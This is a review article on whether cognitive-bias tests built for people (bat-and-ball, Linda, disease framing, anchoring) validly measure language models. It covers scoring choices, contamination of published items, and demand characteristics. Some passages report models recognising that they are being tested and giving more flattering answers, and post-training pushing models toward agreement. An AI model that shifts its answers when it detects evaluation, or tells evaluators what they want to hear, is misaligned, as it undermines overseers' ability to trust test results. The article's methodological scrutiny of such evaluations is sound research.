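# The validity of human cognitive-psychology tests when they are given to language models

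## Bias experiments and how they are given to a language model

A bias experiment is a test in which people's answers depart systematically from a norm, or shift with a feature that should not matter. Psychologists have been collecting such tests since the early 1970s. Most are vignettes, short written scenarios followed by a question. This makes them easy to give to a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of human writing how to continue text. The experimenter pastes in the vignette and reads the response. Since 2022, many papers have used this method to report which human biases particular models "have".

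The experiments in these papers test whether a language model trained on human writing also reasons with human biases. People's habits of judgment leave traces in their writing, so a model that imitates the writing may pick up the habits. But psychologists attribute many of these biases to people's reluctance to check a first impression, and it is not obvious that a model has any similar reluctance. Human writing also includes psychology textbooks, so a model may have learned the textbook account of a bias without sharing the bias.

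The answer matters in practice because people now let models judge and decide. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to models, lists healthcare, education and scientific discovery among the fields that use them. If an irrelevant number in one file shifts a model's estimate of a fair loan or a likely diagnosis, irrelevant numbers may shift its estimates in every file it handles. A false report of bias also does harm, because engineers could spend months correcting an error that appears only in one famous wording of a puzzle.

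### Four textbook tests

The bat-and-ball problem is the first of three short problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* to measure whether people check their first answer. A bat and a ball together cost 1.10 dollars, and the bat costs one dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind first, but if the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost 1.10 dollars and the two together would cost 1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, then *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so *x* is 0.05, or five cents.

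Frederick gave the three problems to 3,428 people, mostly students. They averaged 1.24 correct answers; 33% got none right and 17% got all three. He gives no percentage for the bat-and-ball problem alone, but nearly everyone who missed it answered ten cents, and in the margins he found "10" crossed out next to "5" but never the reverse. Nick Byrd's summary, *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, describes 59 follow-up studies that Meyer and Frederick published in 2023, with more than 73,000 participants. Close to half of the online participants kept answering ten cents after the experimenters told them it was wrong. People do far better on a version in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same, so part of the human error comes from the convenient round numbers.

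In the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, participants read about a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. They then choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of 142 students chose it in the plainest version of the test. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people make it because they judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist far more than a bank teller.

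The disease-framing problem, published by the same two researchers in 1981, differs in that no single answer is wrong. A disease will kill 600 people unless the authorities act. One group of participants chooses between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. Another group chooses between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody dies. The two pairs of options describe the same outcomes, so the wording should not affect the choice. But 72% chose the certain option when the options were described as lives saved, and 78% chose the gamble when they were described as deaths. Because the norm applies to the two answers together, an experimenter can test for framing only by running both versions.

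Anchoring also needs two groups. In Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration of 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or at 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The wheel carries no information, but the median estimate was 25 after the low number and 45 after the high one. The anchoring index expresses how far the estimates follow the anchors:

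$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median after high anchor} - \text{median after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}} = \frac{45 - 25}{65 - 10} \approx 0.36$$

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. Zero is clearly the right value when the anchor comes from a wheel of fortune, but less clearly so when it is something like a seller's asking price, which may be evidence of the item's value.

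Each of these tests has a canonical item, which is its published textbook wording, and a paradigm, which is the general design that an experimenter could fill with other names and numbers. The claim that a model shows anchoring is about the paradigm, but the evidence for it is often a handful of canonical items.

### From a prompt to a data point

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. In the notation of Ye and colleagues:

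$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t}; \theta)$$

Here *x*ₜ is the next token, *x*₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it (the vignette and whatever the model has already written), and θ is the billions of numbers that training has fixed. The program then picks a token, appends it and repeats.

How the program picks a token depends on a setting called temperature. Suppose a model is about to name an option in the Linda problem and gives probability 0.6 to the feminist bank teller, 0.3 to the bank teller and 0.1 to some third option. At temperature 1, the program draws from these probabilities directly. At any other temperature *T* above 0, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one, so at 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token. A researcher who runs the item many times will therefore report a conjunction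 error in about 60% of runs at temperature 1, 78% at 0.5 and 100% at 0, although the model's original probabilities are the same each time. These figures are shares of one model's runs, so they differ in kind from the 85% for students, which is a share of people.

The system prompt and the model's training also affect its answers. Chat products usually place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's text, and the model processes both as text to condition on. The models that the public uses are first trained to predict the next token on a huge corpus, which produces a base model. Post-training then makes the model follow instructions and behave as an assistant, often by rewarding responses that human raters prefer. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, warns that such rewards can make models tend to agree.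 Some models, for example, endorse both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

The experimenter must turn the model's text output into data. One way is to read the probabilities of the tokens that name the options, without having the model write an answer. Another is to have the model answer many times and count how often it chooses each option. If the model may reason at length first, the experimenter can ask for the final answer after a fixed marker and extract it with a script, or have a person or a second model read the whole response. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) advises comparing several scoring methods where possible. The methods can give different results; Ye and colleagues cite work on language tests in which the token probabilities did not agree with the model's stated choice. The experimenter must also decide how to treat refusals and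 answers such as "it depends". One complete set of these choices (model, prompt, settings, items, and rules for reading and excluding answers) is called a specification, and every reported bias score is the result of a particular specification.

### What a score can mean

In psychology, a test's construct is the property it is supposed to measure, such as susceptibility to anchoring. Its reliability is the degree to which it gives the same result when someone repeats it or gives it in an equivalent form. Its validity is the degree to which evidence supports the interpretation of its results.

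Reliability comes first because the correlation between a test and any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore show a correlation of at most about 0.63, even with a perfectly measured criterion. Repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test barely changes people's scores. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, followed 14,053 online workers who took it up to 25 times, and found a gain of only 0.024 correct items per exposure. Later scores predicted other behaviour as well as earlier ones did. We cannot assume that either result holds for a language model, whose training data may contain the item and its answer many times.

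At temperature 0, a model almost always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so a researcher can easily report near-perfect consistency across repeated runs. This is little evidence that the model would give the same answer to an equivalent wording, and models tend to be inconsistent across equivalent wordings. Lin adds that the setting with the highest consistency may be the least representative of how people ordinarily use the model.

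A valid test needs more than a stable score. Lin adopts a strict condition from measurement theory, that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in whoever takes the test and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. On this view, validity belongs to an interpretation of scores from a particular kind of respondent. Decades of work on how students answer the Linda problem support one interpretation of a student's answer, but that work does not justify interpreting a program's answer the same way just because the words match.

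How much evidence researchers need depends on what they claim. Lin sets aside the use of models as tools, such as for sorting survey responses, and arranges claims about the models themselves in levels. A claim at each level must also meet the requirements of the levels below it. The examples in this table apply these levels to the Linda problem.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
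| Describing a model's behaviour | "This model commits the conjunction fallacy." | Consistent answers across repeats and equivalent wordings; evidence that the items measure the construct; controls for prompt and settings |
| Simulating people | "This model can stand in for student participants." | All of the above, plus a match with the answers or effects found in a specified human population, which must survive changes of format and task |
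| Explaining human cognition | "This model's errors show why people make theirs." | All of the above, plus evidence that the model's internal processes are informative about human ones |

Even the requirements in the first row are quite demanding. A sentence such as "the model chose the feminist bank teller in 60 of 100 runs of this prompt" needs only honest record-keeping. Calling the result a conjunction fallacy brings in a psychological construct, so the first row's requirements apply. Most reports of biases in language models make a first-row claim and some drift towards the second row, but readers can't always tell which from the title.

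### Binz and Schulz's experiments on GPT-3

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022; journal version 2023) was among the first studies in this programme and remains the usual starting point. Binz and Schulz tested Davinci, the most powerful version of OpenAI's GPT-3, a now-historical model with 175 billion parameters. They began with twelve vignettes from the literature, set the temperature to 0 and recorded the answers.

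| Vignette | GPT-3's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Linda | Feminist bank teller | Wrong |
| Cab: how probably was the cab blue, given a fallible witness and few blue cabs? | 0.4 | Right |
| Hospital: does a large or a small hospital have more days with over 60% boys? | About the same | Wrong (the small one) |
| Toma: which question best finds out why a boy is late for school? | The suitable one, in both versions | Right |
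| Diagnosis: which of two medical tests better separates two diseases? | The one that tends to confirm the likelier disease | Wrong |
| Wason's cards: which cards test the rule "a vowel has an even number behind it"? | A and 7 | Right |
| Cognitive Reflection Test, three items | 10 cents, 100 minutes, 24 days | Wrong, three times |
| Blickets: which object switches on a machine? | The correct object | Right |
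| Allergy: which flowers should go? | The correct ones | Right |
| Pills: would the man have died without this pill? | Correct on all four questions | Right |

Six answers were right, and Binz and Schulz classed all twelve as human-like. The second figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an answer counted as human-like if it was either correct or a common human mistake. In the cab problem, people commonly neglect the scarcity of blue cabs, but GPT-3 came close to the correct figure of about 0.41 (0.15 × 0.8 divided by the sum of 0.15 × 0.8 and 0.85 × 0.2). In Wason's task, most people turn over A and 4, but GPT-3 did not. Both of its answers still counted as human-like. An answer failed only if it was neither correct nor a plausible human mistake, such as choosing the extra option in the Linda problem, that she belongs to the National Rifle Association. Binz and Schulz also recorded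 only one run of each prompt.

Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3's answers to these vignettes were not enough for it to pass as a human participant. The scenarios came from famous experiments, so they, or similar ones, were quite possibly in GPT-3's training data. A mismatch in their card prompt is consistent with this, though they do not mention it. The prompt describes cards with a number on one side and a coloured patch on the other, but then shows A, K, 4 and 7 and asks about vowels. GPT-3 gave the textbook solution to the puzzle that the garbled prompt resembles.

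Their second reason for doubt was that GPT-3 made errors after small changes to the problems. When they asked for the probability that the cab was black, in a city whose two companies run only green and blue cabs, GPT-3 answered 0.2. When they listed the four cards in the order 4, 7, A, K, it chose A and K, although it had correctly chosen A and 7 before. They changed the bat-and-ball problem to state, nonsensically, that the bat cost one dollar more than the *bat*, and GPT-3 still answered ten cents. They also recast the pill problem as a box that makes a sound when certain objects touch it. GPT-3 answered that a green object alone would set off the box, but when asked why the object would not, it answered that the object would not.

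Errors on the four changed problems have different implications. Reordering the cards does not change the right answer, so an error there suggests sensitivity to layout. The black cab version changes the right answer, and the version in which the bat costs more than itself has none, so errors on these suggest that GPT-3 was completing a familiar text regardless of the changes to the question. The last question about the box presupposes something false, and people can also get leading questions wrong. Four hand-picked cases cannot be used to estimate how often such failures occur, but they show that "ten cents" from GPT-3 was weak evidence of a hasty first impression, because it gave the same answer when the question had no right answer.

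Binz and Schulz therefore turned to tasks in which a program generates the text trial by trial and adds GPT-3's choices and their outcomes to the prompt. In the first task, the player makes either one or six free choices between two options with uncertain payoffs. Over the whole experiment, GPT-3 fell short of the best possible play by an average of 2.72 points per choice, compared with 3.24 for people. But people try the less familiar option more often when many choices remain, because they can use what they learn in later choices, and GPT-3 showed no such effect. It tended to repeat whichever option had appeared more often in the prompt. Binz and Schulz attribute this partly to its training text, in which a phrase that has just occurred is likely to occur again.

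A second task tested planning. The player sends a spaceship that usually reaches the chosen planet, and trades for treasure wherever it lands. If treasure turns up after a rare detour, a player who understands the odds will switch ships next time, while a player acting from habit will choose the same ship again. Across 200 simulated games, GPT-3 tended to switch. By this measure it deliberated, although it had given the impulsive answer all three times on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Binz and Schulz noted this conflict between two tests that are supposed to bear on the same construct.

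The third task tested causal reasoning with a story about substances in wine casks. When told that substance A produces both B and C, GPT-3 correctly predicted that adding B by hand would not make C more likely. Binz and Schulz then changed the structure so that B produces A and A produces C, so adding B should make C more likely. GPT-3's predictions stayed the same. They concluded that its earlier success had probably been accidental, which they could not have learned from a single vignette.

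The remaining task came closest to a bias experiment. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 choices between gambles from an existing data set. Davinci did better than chance but worse than people, and the three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance. Binz and Schulz then compared GPT-3's choice probabilities on pairs of problems from Kahneman and Tversky's work on risky choice. They found three of six human biases: framing, a preference for certainty, and a tendency to give too much weight to differences between small probabilities. (Ye and colleagues credit the study with finding anchoring as well, but the 2022 preprint reports no anchoring test.) In one pair, the player either receives 1,000 dollars and chooses between a gamble for another 1,000 and a sure 500, or receives 2,000 dollars and chooses between a gamble on losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500. The possible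 final sums are the same in both versions. GPT-3's probability of gambling was 0.52 in the first and 0.62 in the second. People also gamble more in the second version, but GPT-3's shift was small compared with the 50 points in the disease problem.

Although a program had assembled these prompts, the bias comparison used sums of money and probabilities from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 work, which may have appeared in the training data, as may the Linda problem. Prior exposure could also explain good results. According to Hagendorff and colleagues, human-like biases had largely disappeared from the newest models by 2024. They suggested that the tests had become too easy or that the test material had leaked into the training data.

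## Published test items in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contain the test item, its answer or its published human results. Textbook bias experiments are highly prone to it because each paradigm has a few famous items that textbooks, lecture notes and forums have repeated for decades, usually with the solution and a remark about how many people get it wrong. Many researchers have nevertheless used these items unchanged. In *Is Machine Psychology here?*, Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024) reviewed 25 psychological studies of language models and found that 16 took no measures against contamination and that nine of those did not mention the problem.

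### What a model may have learned

A model can learn several things from a web page about the bat-and-ball problem, including the wording of the item. The wording alone does not help it much. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) showed this in *LogProber* by deliberately contaminating Llama 1 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. They wrote seven new problems in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test and mixed them into 52,000 training examples, so that the model was trained on each one 30 times. When the model learned to predict only the questions, its accuracy on them did not improve. Learned wording can still mislead an experimenter who edits the item, because the model may continue the familiar text regardless of the edit. GPT-3 may have done this when Binz and Schulz asked it about a bat that cost more than itself.

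The page probably also gives the correct answer and explains it. The model's accuracy became very high when Yax and colleagues trained it on questions together with their answers, and also when they trained it to predict only the answers. After such training, the answer "five cents" is no evidence that a model checks its first impressions. A model can also learn from textbooks that the two versions of the disease-framing problem are equivalent, and so choose the same option in both.

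Pages about these problems also quote the wrong answers. A model trained on a sentence like "Most people say ten cents" can learn to give that answer without anything like a hasty judgment. It can also learn the published percentages. If its answers over many runs matched the percentages for the disease problem, it would show the human framing effect of 50 percentage points.

Changing the numbers in a test item does not settle whether a model has learned the human error from its training data. *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2021) reports a test of GPT-3's davinci model on altered versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which were used because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the originals were in the training data. The model often made the human mistakes even with changed numbers, so it had learned more than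 the common wrong answer "ten cents". It could have learned the human shortcut of subtracting one sum from the other, or it could have had its own tendency to use the simplest calculation.

Finally, a model may have learned a general description of what the experiment shows, for example that people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. This knowledge is the hardest to remove because it also applies to unpublished items. Its effect is also hard to predict, because a model might use the description to avoid the bias, or it might give the answers participants are expected to give, especially if the prompt names the experiment.

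Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, found a similar difference between recall of wording and general knowledge when they tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality, values and morality. They asked each model to produce an item from the questionnaire's name and the item number. On average, the output was no closer to the real item than a short definition of the trait was (a similarity of 0.31, against 0.32 for the definition). But when they showed the models the items and asked which trait each one measured, the average score was 0.94 out of 1, where guessing among five traits would give 0.2. Some of this is probably reading comprehension, since a model could connect "talkative" with extraversion without having seen a personality test. Still, the models could use the knowledge. When the researchers asked GPT-5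 to answer so as to reach a particular score, it missed by 0.1 points on average, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

### Why the error has no fixed direction

Ye and colleagues write that a contaminated model may show inflated performance or may reproduce memorised patterns. On an ordinary exam, reproducing memorised patterns generally inflates performance, because published exam questions come with the right answers. In a bias experiment, the memorised pattern may be the error the experiment tests for.

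A small calculation shows what follows. Suppose a model commits the conjunction fallacy with probability *b* on items that it has never met. On the published Linda problem, it reproduces something it has learned in a share *r* of runs, and what it has learned leads to the error with probability *m*. In the remaining runs it behaves as it would on a new item. Its observed error rate *s* is then

$$s = rm + (1 - r)b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s - b = r(m - b)$$

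The score is too low when *m* is smaller than *b* and too high when *m* is larger. The table applies this to three invented models that have the same underlying tendency.

| Invented model | Error rate on new items (*b*) | Share of runs that reproduce learned text (*r*) | Error rate in those runs (*m*) | Score on the Linda problem (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which learned the solution | 40% | 75% | 0% | 10% |
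| B, which learned the usual human answer | 40% | 75% | 100% | 85% |
| C, which learned a mixture of both | 40% | 75% | 40% | 40% |

A paper about Model A would report that the model had nearly overcome the conjunction fallacy. A paper about Model B would report that its error rate exactly matched the 85% found among students in Tversky and Kahneman's study. Model C's score would be accurate, although three quarters of its answers are recited. Even a researcher who knew that *r* was 75% could not correct any of these scores without also knowing *m*.

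Experimental results also point in both directions. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) compared textbook experiments with versions that had the same structure but invented content. In Asch's conformity experiment, a participant judges the length of a line after hearing several other people give the same wrong answer. Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 46.2% of the textbook trials but only 3.8% of the invented ones, as one would expect if it was reproducing a famous result. With gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the framing effect was larger on invented content than on the textbook disease problem. These comparisons involve different models, and in both cases the prompt named the experiment. The conformity prompt also described the model as warm and cooperative. We can't estimate the typical size of the distortion from these results, but they are a good reason not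 to assume that published items always inflate an effect or always reduce it.

Whether a model favors the intuitive or the correct answer may change during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes testing models at successive points in training on several Cognitive Reflection problems, with 200 variants of each generated from templates. OLMo3-32B switched back and forth between the intuitive and the correct answers once its training was well advanced. The smaller OLMo3-7B mostly stayed with the intuitive answer on the bat-and-ball problem and a similar problem about lily pads. Solutions learned from the training data are only one possible cause of the switching. Whatever the cause, the finished model's score depends partly on when its developers stopped training it.

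### Searching the training data

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 have measured models' exposure to bias vignettes with any of the methods below. Most of the available figures are for questionnaires and exam questions. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) mentions as a general concern that the disease problem may be in training data.

The most direct method is to search the training data for the item. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting word ratings from models, recommends this for fully open models, whose developers publish the training data. A match is unusually informative because the researcher can read the surrounding text and see whether the item is followed by the solution, the common error, or neither. This gives some idea of *m*, the quantity that the invented example required.

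Finding a test item in the training data does not show that it affected the model, since the item may have appeared only once among trillions of tokens. Failing to find it is even weaker evidence, because a search rules out only the strings that the researcher looked for. Even the bat-and-ball problem circulates in versions priced in dollars and in pounds. A search for the English wording will also miss translations and essays that describe the error without quoting the problem.

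Outsiders cannot search the training data of closed models, so some researchers search the web instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares web searching with a behavioural test on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The web search flagged 13.8% of the questions. When six models had to fill in hidden parts of the questions, 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation. In science and technology subjects the gap between the two methods was about 38 percentage points, and the paper concludes that web searches seriously underestimate exposure in closed models. That is probably right, but part of the gap could arise because a capable model can guess some hidden words without having seen the question.

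### Asking the model to complete or identify an item

Asking a model to fill in hidden words can test whether a closed model was trained on an item, because the method needs only the model's text output. The experimenter cuts off a vignette, or masks a word in it, and checks whether the model supplies the published wording. A correct answer is stronger evidence when the missing text is hard to guess. Any reader can complete "the bat costs one dollar more than the" with "ball". It is much harder to guess from Linda's age and character that she studied philosophy, and a model that goes on to reproduce her whole description was almost certainly trained on it.

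Han and colleagues had a psychology expert choose the most informative word in each questionnaire item, then masked that word and asked 21 models to recover it. The models succeeded 39% of the time on average, with GPT-5 at 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 64%. The average is hard to interpret because no model is known for certain to have never seen the questionnaires. As a rough substitute for such a model, they used the success rate at the tenth percentile of the models tested. This rate was 16% for the best-known personality questionnaire and 41% for one on values. Either even the weakest models had learned many of the values items, or the masked words were easy to guess.

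A model's failure to complete a test item is poor evidence that the item was absent from its training data. A model can learn what a text means without being able to recite it, and post-training can make a model refuse to reproduce published text.

Other tests check whether a model can identify the study rather than recall its wording. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 258 experiments on human thinking. For 175 of them, the researchers showed models the instructions, questions and example trials with the identifying details removed. Without search tools, the models had to name the paper, its authors and its year, and state their confidence. A program scored each proposed title by the number of characters that would have to change to match the real one. A correct title is good evidence that the model has seen the study or a description of it. A near miss is weaker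 evidence, because many psychology papers have titles that describe the task. Even a correct title does not show whether the model also learned the results.

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a check for whether a model can recall published results. The researchers gave a model a paper's reference and main claim, without any data, and asked for the effect size. They flagged the paper as possibly contaminated if the answer came within 0.05 of the published value in Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The same method could test for recall of the disease problem's 72% and 78%. Some lucky guesses will be flagged by mistake. A model that can recall a result also may not answer as the participants did, just as a psychology lecturer can quote the 85% from the Linda problem and still answer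 the problem correctly.

Researchers can also search a model's explanations of its choices for signs that it saw the test in training, but they have to read the matches in context. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of simulated asset markets, searched for names and phrases from the original human experiments. OpenAI's o3 produced the most matches, and the word "laboratory" alone appeared 311 times in 1,800 explanations. But o3 had used the word while working out how to maximise its earnings, and most of the other matching words appeared only once or twice.

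### Comparing the original with a paraphrase

The best evidence on actual bias items comes from the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of the question. Yax and colleagues keep a running total of each token's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. If the model has learned the text, the total soon stops rising because the model predicts each new word with near certainty. They sort the successive totals, and the score is the logarithm of the area under the resulting curve. A low score means a familiar text, and they found that scores below 1 usually indicated contamination.

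One study compared seven classic reflection problems with seven new ones of its own, including one in which a scarf costs 210 euros more than a hat. The new problems could not have been in Llama 1 7B's training data, because they were published after its training ended. The model's average score was −0.40 for the classic problems and 2.64 for the new ones. This is strong evidence that the model had learned the wording of the classic problems, but it covers only one small model from 2023.

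The method can miss contamination when a model has been trained only on the answers. In the deliberate contamination test, training on questions with answers lowered the average score on the new items from 2.98 to −0.83, and training on the questions alone also made them look familiar. Training on the answers alone did not, although it raised the model's accuracy. This gap is serious because post-training commonly rewards a model only for its answers, so an assistant could have learned the solution to a problem whose wording still looks new by this measure.

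Ordinary language can also make a test item falsely appear to have been in the training data. Trott, Michaelov and colleagues explain in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* (2026) that a modern model can assign a high probability to "feed my iguana" even if the phrase was not in its training data, because it has learned that iguanas appear in the same contexts as snakes and other pets. A smoothly written original may therefore have a higher probability than an awkward paraphrase even if the model was trained on neither. Comparing the original with several paraphrases that use equally common words is fairer than comparing it with one.

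One alternative method examines only the model's answers. According to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025), it assumes that a model gives more uniform answers to questions from its training data. But a model also gives uniform answers when it is confident. When Yax and colleagues tried the method on MMLU with Qwen2.5, a much stronger model, it flagged even the questions they had kept out of their own training set. The method is even less suited to bias experiments, because a strongly biased model gives the same wrong answer every time, and the researcher would be treating one observation as evidence of both bias and contamination.

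The answer-based method works on any closed model. Comparing the question's probability with that of a paraphrase requires the probability of each token in the prompt, which many commercial services do not provide. Yax and colleagues suggest estimating these probabilities by sampling each token many times, but this is expensive.

### Using items newer than the model

Researchers can avoid having to check whether a model has seen a test item by using only items published after its training cutoff, the date at which its developers stopped collecting text. This works on closed models, and if the date is right, the model cannot have learned the exact item before then. But the date comes from the developer, and *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* warns that outsiders cannot necessarily verify it. Developers may also use newer text in post-training, and a model with a search tool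 can look up the item during the test. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to record the cutoff, if known, the model version and the test date.

New test items can also enter the training data of later models once they are published. The scarf-and-hat problem was new to Llama 1, but Yax and colleagues printed their problems in an appendix next to the originals, so later models may have learned both. Even a newly written item is new only in its wording. A model given a new anchoring item, for example, has had decades of writing about anchoring to learn from. Bose rightly claims only that his invented materials reduce the overlap with likely training data, since nobody can verify that a text is absent from a corpus.

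### The reply that people read about these tests too

One might argue that contamination is harmless because people read about bias experiments too. Psychologists disagree about how much prior exposure matters. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) cites one human study whose title calls familiarity a limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test and another whose title calls the test robust to multiple exposures. The large study by Meyer and colleagues supports the view that contamination is harmless, since its online workers barely improved with repetition.

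But taking a test again is different from reading the solution. Llama 1 7B was trained on each new problem about as many times as the most experienced of those workers had seen the old ones. When the training included only the questions, its accuracy did not improve, much like the workers'. Its accuracy rose when the training included the answers. Most published accounts of the bat-and-ball problem include the answer, so a model's exposure to it is closer to reading the solution repeatedly than to retaking the test.

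The human figures also come largely from people who had no chance to read about the experiments. Tversky and Kahneman's students answered the Linda problem before there was a paper about it. Comparing their 85% with the score of a model trained on forty years of commentary on that paper means comparing an unexposed group with a heavily exposed one. Researchers can ask human participants whether they have seen the item before, and analyse those who have separately. All runs of a model share the same training, so running it more times will not produce an unexposed answer.

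The objection holds if the lesson generalises. Suppose a model has learned from textbooks to ignore irrelevant numbers, and also ignores them in loan applications and medical records it has not seen before. Its low anchoring score is then accurate, as it would be for a person who learned to avoid the error by studying statistics. A researcher cannot use the wheel-of-fortune question to distinguish this model from one that has only learned the percentage of United Nations members that are African. The researcher has to test both models on unfamiliar cases, such as the loan applications.

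## When the model recognises the experiment

A participant who works out what the experimenter hopes to find can distort an experiment, even without having seen any of its items before. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) used the term demand characteristics for the cues that convey the hypothesis to the participant. These cues can include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Orne remarked that if students take the same test before and after a treatment, even the dullest will realise that something is supposed to change.

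Orne thought that participants act on such guesses because they want the study to succeed. He found them compliant. When an experimenter asked acquaintances to do five push-ups, those who had agreed to do a favour typically asked "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically asked "Where?" In another trial, people spent hours adding up random digits, 224 sums to a sheet, even though a card told them to tear up each sheet they finished. These informal trials had three or four people in each group, so they illustrate the compliance but don't measure it.

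In a better-controlled study, Orne and a colleague tested whether cues alone could produce effects that other researchers had attributed to sensory deprivation. They left people for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, which deprived them of very little. Some had a red panic button. A control group of ten had no button and were told that they were controls. The two groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, though only six differences were significant at the lenient 10% level.

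Guessing the hypothesis and acting on it are separate steps. In *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, Corneille and Lush distinguish participants' awareness of the hypothesis from their motivation to comply with it and from how they comply, such as by faking a response or imagining the situation. A participant may guess correctly and resist, or comply with a wrong guess. Orne suspected that very obvious cues often backfire, because people who see exactly what the experimenter expects try especially hard to be honest. Likewise, evidence that a model can identify an experiment is not yet evidence that this changed its answer.

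### How a model could act out an experiment it has never seen

Training could lead language models to give the answers an experiment seems to expect, as human participants may do when they wish to help science. A model that has learned from textbooks how people answer anchoring problems may answer a newly written item the same way because the prompt resembles those accounts. Post-training also tends to reward agreement, which may lead the model to give whatever answer the prompt seems to call for. Searching the training data for the item would not reveal either effect.

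Experimenters who test models do have one advantage over Orne. A student who has read one version of the disease-framing problem remembers it when reading the other, and can guess what the comparison is for. A model retains nothing from an earlier conversation unless the software supplies it, so experimenters can present each version in a new conversation. They lose this advantage if they put both versions in the same one.

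Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found evidence that models can recognise a test from its questions. They gave eight models, released between 2022 and 2024, a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, in batches of one to twenty questions, with a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4's answers became more flattering as the batches grew. When the batch size increased from one question to twenty, its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 on a five-point scale, and its score for neuroticism, the one trait on which people prefer a low score, fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift across all five traits was 1.20 human standard deviations.

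When Salecha and colleagues showed the models five randomly chosen questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. The researchers attribute the flattering answers to this ability. The comparison between models supports this explanation only loosely. GPT-3.5 recognised the survey least often, but its scores shifted by 0.48 human standard deviations between batches of one question and batches of ten, which is less than Claude 3 Opus (0.62) but more than Claude 3 Haiku (0.29).

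A larger batch also differs from a single question in other ways. For instance, the model's early answers become part of the text it continues, so a slight bias in them could grow. Another test suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. When the prompt said that GPT-4 was completing a Big Five survey, its answers shifted even with only one question in the prompt, and by about as much as when it received five questions at once.

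Memorised wording can't explain the shift either, because paraphrased questions produced a similar one. Only reversing the questions with negations reduced the shift much, from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. But it is not obvious that the single-question scores are more valid than the others. All five lay between 2.87 and 3.64, close to the neutral midpoint of 3. GPT-4 may have given non-committal answers to isolated statements but described a pleasant assistant when given a whole questionnaire.

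Researchers can also look for recognition in a reasoning trace, the working that some models write before they answer. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, studied temporal illusions, in which equal stretches of time feel longer or shorter depending on what happens in them. They turned five of these illusions into pairs of short stories, such as an evening full of chores and an evening spent watching a ceiling fan, and asked 60 people and 14 models which had felt longer. On average, the models chose the answer predicted by the psychological literature 17 percentage points more often than people did.

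Recall of published findings might explain the gap, so Bao and Srikumar searched the traces of one model, Qwen3-32B. In 386 of 1,000 traces, the model referred to psychological research or a named theory, although the prompt had not asked for a psychological explanation. The stories were new, so the model was not repeating a memorised test item. The question may have been a cue, because it stated that the two events lasted equally long and then asked which felt longer, which people seldom do outside psychology.

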